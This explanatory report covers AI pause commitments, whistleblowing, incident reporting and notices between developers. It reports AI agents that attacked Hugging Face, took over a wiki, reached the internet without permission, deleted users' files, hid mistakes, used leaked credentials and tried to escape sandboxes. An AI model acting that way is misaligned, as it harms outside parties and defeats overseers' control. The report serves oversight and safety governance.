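# Whistleblowing and Incident Reporting Among AI Developers as Support for Pause Commitments

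## Pause commitments and the information they depend on

A pause commitment is a promise by an AI company to stop specified training, deployment or publication when a stated danger condition arises. It matters most for frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train AI models at or near the most capable level. These commitments appear in the companies' own safety frameworks, joint pledges to governments, and researchers' proposals for the whole industry.

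The condition that triggers a pause is usually the result of a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could cause severe harm, such as by mounting a serious cyberattack or helping someone build a biological weapon. A pause commitment therefore needs more information than a general moratorium, which halts everyone's work whatever the tests show. Someone has to run the test and report the result honestly, and if other companies are to stop as well, someone has to tell them.

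### The parts of a commitment

Alaga and Schuett (2023), working at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, developed the idea of pause commitments in detail in *Coordinated pausing*. Any such commitment must specify what triggers the pause, which activities stop, who decides, and what must happen before work resumes.

Their scheme triggers a pause each time a model fails a set of dangerous capability evaluations, but they do not define what counts as failing. They want a very high threshold because a pause costs so much, yet a threshold that lets a dangerous model through defeats the purpose. Three years later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, acknowledges that Anthropic cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

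During a pause, the developer stops training the failed model, including fine-tuning it, and stops training similar models. It does not deploy any of them. It also restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and holds back related research so that others cannot quickly copy the result. A company cannot restrict access to a model once it has put the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) online for anyone to download, so Alaga and Schuett ask participants not to release frontier models that way. "Similar" could refer to architecture, size, training data or computing power. They do not choose among these, although the choice determines which other companies have to stop.

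Alaga and Schuett suggest making the safety threshold for resuming higher than the danger threshold, so that a model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. Each developer, the developers as a group, an auditor or a regulator could make the decision to resume. If each developer decides for itself, Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed.

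### Coordinated pausing in five steps

Coordinated pausing extends one company's pause to its competitors. Alaga and Schuett set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the finding and pause their own work on similar models.
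4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safety precautions in place, preferably under the eye of a third party.
5. Developers resume only when they reach the safety thresholds.

Developers can follow the steps because of public pressure alone, a contract between them with financial penalties, or a law that a regulator enforces. Alaga and Schuett favour a fourth arrangement, the mutual auditor, in which one outside evaluator tests several developers' models and may tell each developer what it finds in the others' models. They think this comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. They regard the voluntary version, which relies only on public pressure, as a stopgap. The companies' published frameworks most resemble that version.

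### Where the information can fail

The scheme can fail before anyone pauses if a developer finds a danger and doesn't report it, or never looks for one. Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip evaluations, because they take time and companies have reasons to release models quickly. A company can also run the evaluations in a way that keeps its model below the threshold, intentionally or not. In each case, outsiders may be unable to distinguish the model from one that passed.

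Employees are better placed to know whether a test ran at all, or whether a manager changed the test after a bad result. Alaga and Schuett suggest a whistleblower programme. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports danger or wrongdoing at the company, either internally or to outsiders. For example, an employee who learned that the company had decided against evaluating a frontier model could tell an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator. In the voluntary version of the scheme, monitoring relies on such reports and on regulators' occasional requests for information. An employee can reveal that nobody tested for a capability, but not what the test would have found.

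The scheme can also fail after the first company has stopped. Its rivals may be training models of similar size on similar data, and if they never hear of the finding, they will continue towards the same capability. The remedy is a notice, a message about a dangerous finding or incident that reaches other developers directly, through publication or through a third party. Companies have reasons to withhold notices, since publishing a bad result invites scrutiny and unpredictable press, and warning competitors raises questions under competition law. Notices can also be abused. Alaga and Schuett point out that where several auditors can each trigger a pause, a developer that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up, so recipients need some way to check the notices they receive.

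Neither remedy achieves much alone. Managers who hide a result will not send a notice about it, so a staff report may be the only way it comes out. But a staff report that stops one company's training run may add little safety if four rivals continue. Two of the largest developers have since written that concern into their policies.

### What the developers have promised

In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including the five named above. Each company agreed to publish a framework defining intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risk below those levels. If details were too sensitive to publish, the companies agreed to share them with trusted bodies, including their home governments. The pledge was voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking it.

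Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had such a framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, and the 2024 edition kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the pause commitment but lowered none of the company's existing protections. It is less clear how firm the old commitment had been. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite conceded that readers could easily have taken the earlier policy as a commitment to pause unilaterally, and held Anthropic responsible for that impression.

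Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections fall short of theirs. To count as "highly capable", a model must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress must have accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated AI research. A finding that a model could help design a novel biological weapon would not by itself meet that definition. Under the policy, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases beyond the two listed, but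 the decision would be at its discretion.

Both situations also require Anthropic to know what its rivals have built and how well they have secured it. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies and will have to use its best judgment. Such a promise is weaker without notices, because a company that knows little about its competitors can seldom establish that the condition holds.

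OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into a High level and a more severe Critical level. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* covered the framework's clause on competitors. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to address legal duties in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework may not last in its current form, because OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 after pausing some of its training, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported.

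| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Delays work on highly capable models as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures and its own fall short; otherwise at its discretion | Halts further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards; requires safeguards before deployment at the High level |
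| Telling governments or other developers | Publishes risk reports every three to six months, with redactions; shares policy proposals on novel chemical and biological threats with policymakers; has no stated duty to notify rivals | Publishes reports on capabilities and safeguards with new launches; covers California and EU duties in a separate framework |
| If a rival goes ahead | May end a delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not increase |

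The frameworks that the other three companies published in 2025 differed considerably. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had the plainest stopping rule. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome if it could not mitigate the risk, and would not release one that gave significant help towards such an outcome. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform government authorities when a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but warned that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI undertook to notify law enforcement of an imminent threat and to shut a system down temporarily if running it would materially raise the chance of a catastrophe. Companies revise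 these texts often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so anyone judging a current commitment should check for a later edition.

### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

The best measurements concern eight older voluntary commitments, which the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. One commits the companies to sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies, but none commits them to pausing.

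*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text, and scores all sixteen companies on every indicator. The scores are based only on what each company had itself made public by December 31, 2024, not on leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

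The average score was 52.3%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied for the highest score at 83.3%, while Google scored 80.0%, Meta 66.7% and Apple 13.3%, the lowest. xAI was not a signatory. All sixteen companies received credit for belonging to a forum for exchanging information because they had joined a consortium set up by a US government institute, but only seven (43.75%) showed that they shared information with other companies. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public information with the government, as they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

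A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. It does not prove a broken promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any evidence. A point does not show that a warning ever reached a competitor, either. The scores do show that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, an outsider could not confirm about half of what they had promised. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design of the pledge, which included no monitoring mechanism. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to report on it. The problem is more acute for a pause commitment, because the evidence that a company should have paused is usually in its own test results.

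### The calls for a coordinated slowdown in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must together slow the improvement of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* described the steps. First, Anthropic would unilaterally give independent evaluators the access of an employee, including the ability to report incidents. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits, with government involvement where necessary. The third step would be coordination with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expected to be much harder. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal and promised to admit evaluators too. In November OpenAI's *Our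 first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organisations.

On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had on its own delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage in which he attributes the delay to a higher standard for security and alignment (keeping a model's behaviour in line with what its developers intend), not to any incident. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*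 (2026), and Amodei argued that only legislation could make compliance widespread. Within hours Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability.

Anthropic's policy contains the fullest case against a longer pause by one company. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others train and deploy without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The argument assumes that influence depends on staying near the front. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi disputes how much it proves, arguing that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself. How much a lone pause would reduce safety depends on how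 far rivals would get in the meantime, which a company can only estimate from outside.

Even the six-week delay is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on an independent blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. But the company's stock-market prospectus, filed on October 26, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The blogger accepts that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An evaluator with an employee's access could compare the planned and actual dates and, if the terms of access allowed, publish the result.

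## Deciding which findings and events to report

AI developers record far more about their models than any rival or government could read. Before anyone can send a warning, someone has to decide what kinds of findings or events to report and how strong the evidence must be.

### Four kinds of reportable matter

A dangerous finding is evidence that a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, whether or not the model has harmed anyone. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI had early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

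An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its limits, or in which someone compromises the system. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a July incident in which several software developers reported that the model had deleted their files and databases without permission.

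A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) might obtain a working password to a hospital's network during a test and not use it only because the test ended.

A breach of commitment is a failure by the company, such as skipping an evaluation it had promised to run, and can occur without any fault in the model. Staff may be the only people willing to report such a breach. OpenAI (2026) lets employees raise concerns about subjects including company policies, AI safety and the law under its Raising Concerns Policy.

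Some events fit two categories. If an agent leaves its test environment but harms nobody, the event is an incident because the agent escaped its limits, and it may also be a near miss. A reporting form should accept both answers, because people will argue about the label if the duty to report depends on a single one.

### Why reporting cannot wait for harm

Existing collections of AI failures mostly record harm. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues noted in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, all about tangible harm from systems already in use. The database did not track near misses, vulnerabilities or foreseeable risks.

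The test result that triggers a pause often concerns a model that nobody outside the company has used. A database of harms would not include that result until the model had hurt someone, which is too late for the pause to serve its purpose. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. One is an incident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The other is preliminary evidence about the capabilities of its model Astra, not about any damage. A database of harms would have recorded only the first. The OECD's monitor also covers hazards, so it has an entry for the second, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026).

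Near misses can give warning too. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the company did not yet understand what this meant for containing them. A duty to report unauthorised internet access would have put the observation in front of more people before July, though they might not have drawn the right conclusion.

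### The responsible reporting proposal

Kolt and colleagues, ten researchers from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind, designed a reporting system that covers all four kinds of matter. They intend reporting to make developers, governments and experts aware of new risks, push developers towards better safety practices, and give policymakers enough information to regulate well. They divide the information into three categories and vary who receives it.

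| Category | What the developer reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical details of current systems; current and upcoming training runs, including architecture, computing power and data; present and expected uses | Government bodies only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety evaluations before and after deployment; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government bodies, participating developers and independent experts |
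| Mitigations | Alignment methods, safeguards and monitoring; security standards, staff screening and internal reviews, including cases where these did not work or the company did not adopt them | Government bodies, participating developers and independent experts |

A skipped evaluation belongs in the last row, as a procedure the company did not adopt. That row covers more than breaches of commitment, since it also includes procedures the company never promised.

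Only developers that contribute information receive any from the others. Kolt and colleagues intend this rule to attract participants and to stop a company from reading its rivals' reports while keeping its own results private. Independent experts receive the same safety information as the developers and advise governments on what to ask for. A government can also divide the information among its agencies, for example by sending reports on hacking capabilities to a cybersecurity agency.

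The proposal addresses several reasons developers might not report. They may fear losing trade secrets, so the commercially sensitive category goes only to governments. They may fear for their reputation, so reports to other developers and experts can omit the company's name, although readers may be able to guess it from the tests described. A company may also hesitate to report unless its competitors do. Kolt and colleagues suggest that each participant pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Where a law requires reporting, they would add legal protection for companies that report and penalties for those that misreport.

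They also acknowledge that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Developers would then report fewer dangerous findings, leaving less evidence to trigger a pause. Requiring a minimum set of tests would reduce this problem if someone could check that the company had run them properly.

Kolt and colleagues propose a design for reporting but do not test whether companies would comply. They also leave open when a developer must report. The trigger could be a date, such as a number of weeks before release, or a level of capability or risk, which they consider harder to define. A year later, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that AI incident reporting was not yet widely used and that there was little guidance on how to set up the institutions.

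### Tens of thousands of events

Developers now record so many events that choosing a threshold for reporting them is urgent. On September 26, 2026, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of events in which a frontier model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources, who said it could grow much larger.

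The total includes both successful and failed attempts to get past safeguards. Some of the events happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests similar to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In its retelling, Mother Jones presented the behaviour as a product of safety testing, which left out the real-world cases. Most of the events had caused no known harm.

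Developers also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, according to Mills, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. In the article's example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox (a closed test environment) in 1.5% of runs of one experiment, which Anthropic had designed so that the model could not complete the task without escaping. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts. Readers therefore cannot tell from the reported total how dangerous the models are, or whether they are getting worse, without knowing the number of runs and the conditions of each test.

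AI companies have a lot of material to sort through. Altman, explaining why OpenAI's disclosures had been slow, said the company was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. One petabyte is a million gigabytes, which is more than people can read, so software has to choose what they look at.

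### False alarms and missed dangers

Any screen for deciding what to report can miss real problems and flag legitimate activity. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a system that watches customers' agents, warns of both errors and says that a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces misses but increases false alarms.

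An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a developer logs 30,000 events, of which 60 are serious. Its screen catches 90% of the serious events and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 54 serious events and about 599 of the 29,940 others, or about 653 in all. Only one flag in twelve is serious, even though the screen is right about 98% of the time, because serious events are so rare to begin with. The developer could also set the screen more strictly or more loosely (these figures are invented too):

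| Setting | Serious events caught | False alarms | Total flags | Serious events missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 36 | 30 | 66 | 24 |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 54 | 599 | 653 | 6 |
| Loose: catches 98%, wrongly flags 10% | 59 | 2,994 | 3,053 | 1 |

With the strict setting, more than half of the flagged events are serious, but the developer misses 24 serious events. The loose setting misses only one but gives reviewers more than 3,000 cases. Which setting is better depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm that leads to an internal report takes some of a reviewer's time, but if it stops a training run, the developer can lose weeks of work, and in a coordinated pause several companies lose that much.

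The threshold for reporting can therefore be low, but the threshold for pausing must be higher, and a pause should follow a second review. If the developer in the example paused at every flag on the middle setting, eleven in twelve pauses would be mistakes, and its staff would soon stop taking them seriously. If a second team instead examined the 653 flags, upheld 51 of the 54 serious ones and wrongly upheld 12 others, about four in five of the 63 upheld cases would be serious. The second team needs new evidence, such as the full logs or a repeat of the test, because reviewers who reread the same summary will tend to repeat the screen's mistakes. Even a confirmed serious event justifies a pause only if it meets the condition in the commitment.

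A dangerous model may keep training while a finding about it is under review. OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that a developer can temporarily pause one model at the first credible alarm, and wait until the review is complete to decide on a longer pause or ask rivals to stop. The OECD entry dates the pause in Astra's development to early August, when the evidence was still preliminary. After further evaluations, OpenAI confirmed on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

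A second review would not find the six serious events that the middle setting missed. Random checks probably wouldn't either, because a sample of 1,000 unflagged events would contain, on average, 0.2 serious ones. Employees may notice something odd in their own work, so a reporting system should let them submit cases that the software did not flag.

### OpenAI's policy on reporting misalignment

In early September 2026, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that the company had known but not disclosed it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explained that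 the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for an outside party, which OpenAI had a procedure for handling, whereas the wiki activity had looked to the company like a research finding, for which it had no settled procedure.

On September 16 it published one, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee may flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. As Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* described the process, investigators establish what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish. They then assign the case to one of three tracks:

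- If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, usually because it is complex and involves third parties, there is no fixed deadline.

OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, and says it leans towards publishing when it is unsure how much a case matters. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that employees who disagree with a decision not to publish a case can take it to senior leadership. Legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can still delay publication of the details.

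The low bar for flagging a case fits the lesson of the worked example, and the short deadlines improve on OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited to combine several cases, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The six cases it released with the policy ranged from hiding mistakes to using leaked credentials, and one dated from October 2025, eleven months earlier. But the firm deadlines apply to the simpler cases. OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face attack on the slowest track, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. In addition, only people who work for OpenAI decide whether to publish.

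The policy also leaves out much of the information needed to support a pause commitment. A model that carries out a cyberattack because a tester asked for one is following instructions, so the result is not misalignment under OpenAI's definition, however dangerous the capability. A skipped evaluation falls outside the definition too, because it is the company's conduct rather than the model's. Readers cannot use the published cases to estimate how often models misbehave, as OpenAI cautions, because the company selects the cases and does not give the number of runs behind them.

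### What a report should contain

OpenAI's reports are to cover what happened, any harm, how the company discovered it and what it will do next. Kolt and colleagues would also record who was involved and what caused the event. A reader who has to decide whether to pause needs somewhat more. At a minimum, a report should give:

- the kind of matter (finding, incident, near miss or breach), and whether the evidence is preliminary or confirmed;
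- the model and version, and who can currently use it;
- what happened or what the test measured, with dates, the instructions and tools the model had, and the number of runs;
- how and when the developer discovered it;
- the harm done, the harm that could have followed, and anyone affected outside the company;
- the known causes, and what the developer does not yet know;
- the threshold or commitment that the matter bears on;
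- what the developer has stopped or changed, and when it will report again.

The report should leave out details that would help someone repeat an attack. It is harder to decide how much to tell competitors about the model itself. Kolt and colleagues propose that incident reports to other developers describe the hazardous behaviour but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. But under coordinated pausing, those developers are asked to stop work on "similar" models, and they would need some of the omitted information to judge similarity. A government body or a mutual auditor that sees the technical details of several companies' models could compare them and tell the developers only whether their models are similar.

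## Warning other developers

For other developers, a coordinated pause begins when they receive a notice. The company with the dangerous finding has to quickly warn every developer that might be training a similar model, without revealing how to build what it is warning about.

### Three routes for a notice

A developer can notify others by direct message, by public announcement or through a third party. Alaga and Schuett do not estimate how long each route would take, but the number of people who have to act gives a rough idea.

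A developer can send a warning directly to recipients it chooses, such as by email. Without an intermediary, the warning can arrive within hours of the decision to send it. The decision may take longer, because lawyers will want to check what the company may tell a competitor. A direct message misses any developer the sender overlooks or doesn't know is training a similar model. It can also sit unread in the wrong inbox, so each company needs a named contact with the authority to start a test. If a developer decides not to send a warning, no outsider will notice.

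A public announcement can be a blog post, a social media post or an entry in an incident database. It reaches everyone at once, including small and foreign developers that would not be on a private list. Publishing takes minutes, but companies usually investigate first, and OpenAI sets itself no deadline for complex cases. People who want to misuse the capability can read the announcement too, so a careful sender leaves out detail, and a rival may then learn too little to test its own model.

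The third party can be an auditor, an industry body, a regulator or an organisation with members from several sectors, such as the Partnership on AI. Alaga and Schuett think this route could avoid some of the problems with competition law. An auditor that runs the test itself learns the result no later than the developer and can warn other developers immediately, if its contracts allow. If the developer runs the test, the third party has to wait for the developer to report, and a developer that wants to hide the result can choose not to report it. The third party also collects secrets from several companies, and Alaga and Schuett doubt that auditors can protect against theft as well as the largest developers can.

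A sender can combine routes, for example by warning developers privately through an auditor and publishing a shorter account once those developers have tested their models.

### The notice in each version of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett's four versions of coordinated pausing differ mainly in who can make a company pause, and the route of the notice depends on who that is.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who sends the notice, and to whom | Who checks that companies pause |
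|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside evaluators or both | The developer, to the public | Nobody formally; the scheme relies on public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Pausing agreement | An outside evaluator | The developer, to the other companies in the contract | The other companies, which can claim contractual penalties |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor, to every developer it works with | The auditor |
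| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | The developer, to a regulator, which alerts other developers | The regulator, which can impose fines |

Under voluntary pausing, developers publish their results before they deploy a model or publish related research. Outside researchers then examine the results and may press the developer and its rivals to pause. This is slow because rivals feel no pressure until outsiders have read the results and objected. The warning can also come late, since a developer may have known about a capability for months before preparing a release.

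In a pausing agreement, companies promise each other that they will send notices, and an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, settles disputes. A company can still pay the penalty and continue. In a variation, each company signs with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead of with its rivals. A member would have to tell the Forum when its model failed a test, and pause when the Forum reported another member's failure.

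With the mutual auditor, the developer no longer chooses whether to send a warning. Each company promises to pause when the auditor says so and to resume only with the auditor's permission. Companies may resist, because a single auditor's judgement could cost them billions of dollars. It may also be difficult to keep a single auditor, because auditing is profitable and a competitor could attract clients with easier tests. Several auditors could still pass notices to one another, but they would have to agree on what counts as failing.

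OpenAI's embedded evaluators, which include METR, could grow into something similar. An evaluator with that access at two rival companies would know much of what a mutual auditor knows. It could warn one company about the other only if both contracts allowed it to, and Alaga and Schuett suggest making that permission a standard clause.

A legal requirement applies even to companies that would never sign a contract, at least within one country's jurisdiction. The developer has to tell the regulator immediately, and the regulator asks other developers to suspend similar work. Alaga and Schuett think companies are most likely to comply with this version, but they expect legislation to take time and companies to lobby for weaker rules. A regulator might also prefer not to enforce the rules.

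### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum already runs a channel that could carry notices. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. Sharing is voluntary and restricted to members, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, but not xAI.

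The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

A dangerous finding belongs in the last category. An escape from a test environment has no category of its own, but a member could report the weakness that allowed it.

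Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including evaluating models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company that receives a notice may therefore use it to design a test for its own model. None of them mentions stopping or delaying training. The closest is using the information in internal safety policies.

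In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. It did not state how many exchanges there had been, or whether any company had changed its training or release plans in response. A marketing page, *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the agreement to share ways to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models by training on the models' answers. If the report is right, the channel works for a threat that costs all three companies money. Dangerous findings are harder to share, because sharing them may cost the sender money while mainly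 protecting others.

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett recommended that the Frontier Model Forum make a pausing commitment a condition of membership. Two years later, its members signed an agreement to share information. The public descriptions of the agreement include no deadline for sharing and no duty to act on what a member receives, so each company decides what to do next. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not determine whether or how the Forum would enforce the agreement, because the full text was not public. The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

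### Coordinated disclosure, with and without a fix

Software companies have long warned people about dangerous flaws. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes a fix, and the researcher publishes the details once users can install it. Secrecy protects users until the fix is available, and publication then does little harm to anyone who has installed it.

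O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, loosely adapted this process to AI. People can use a dual-use capability for both defence and harm. "Finders", such as developers, evaluators and independent researchers, report evidence of such a capability to a "coordinator", preferably an office of the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", the government agencies, AI companies and other organisations able to reduce the danger. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an office of 15 staff could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million.

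They illustrate the process with an invented case. Partway through a training run, a developer discovers that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The agency confirms the result, and the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to find and repair flaws across several industries. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

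In that story, the defenders repair the targets, and the model remains as capable as before. This can work for hacking because defenders can use the model's own discoveries to see what to fix. Defence is harder in biology. In a second hypothetical case, an AI tool designs viruses that the usual DNA screening would miss, and the response involves new screening methods, vaccines and antibodies. These take much longer than a software update, and other groups might be able to build a similar tool within six to twelve months. The secrecy then has no natural end date, because publication stays dangerous until the defences exist.

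Jailbreaks resemble ordinary software flaws more closely than dangerous capabilities do, because a developer can often block a jailbreak after learning of it. That may be why the Forum's examples of successful sharing include them. A notice about a dangerous capability usually comes without a fix, and the recipient's main options are to test its own model, restrict access to it or stop training. Nobody in O'Brien and colleagues' hacking scenario pauses training. To support a pause, the coordinator would also have to tell rival developers promptly, which the proposal allows but does not focus on.

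Others have proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. ISACs, which are usually in the private sector, let organisations exchange warnings about security threats. In 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators suggested that committees consider whether AI needed one. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a centre covering every AI risk would receive so many reports that it would be slow to spot the most dangerous. They also prefer a government office because such information must be kept secure. If the government does not create one, they suggest a non-governmental coordinator modelled on Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which handles software flaws.

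### A model notice

An information hazard is true information that can help someone cause harm. A notice always carries some, because a developer that was unsure whether a capability was achievable learns that it is. The sender can still limit what else the notice reveals. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that reports to government include the model's identity, the full evaluation results and the planned safeguards, but omit the architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques. A notice to competitors should disclose less than these reports do.

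The table below applies this division to a hypothetical finding that an auditor passes on to several developers. The middle column lists what each developer needs to test its own model.

| Field | Example of what the recipient receives | What the sender or auditor keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Preliminary; an outside evaluator will finish repeating the test on 14 March | Internal correspondence about the finding |
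| Handling | For the recipient's evaluation and security teams only | The sender's name, if the scheme allows anonymous notices |
| Capability | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in server software without human guidance | The flaws themselves and the code that exploits them |
| Test and result | Solved 9 of 40 tasks in version 3 of a named test; the previous model solved none | Solutions and logs of successful runs; the auditor supplies the tasks over a secure channel |
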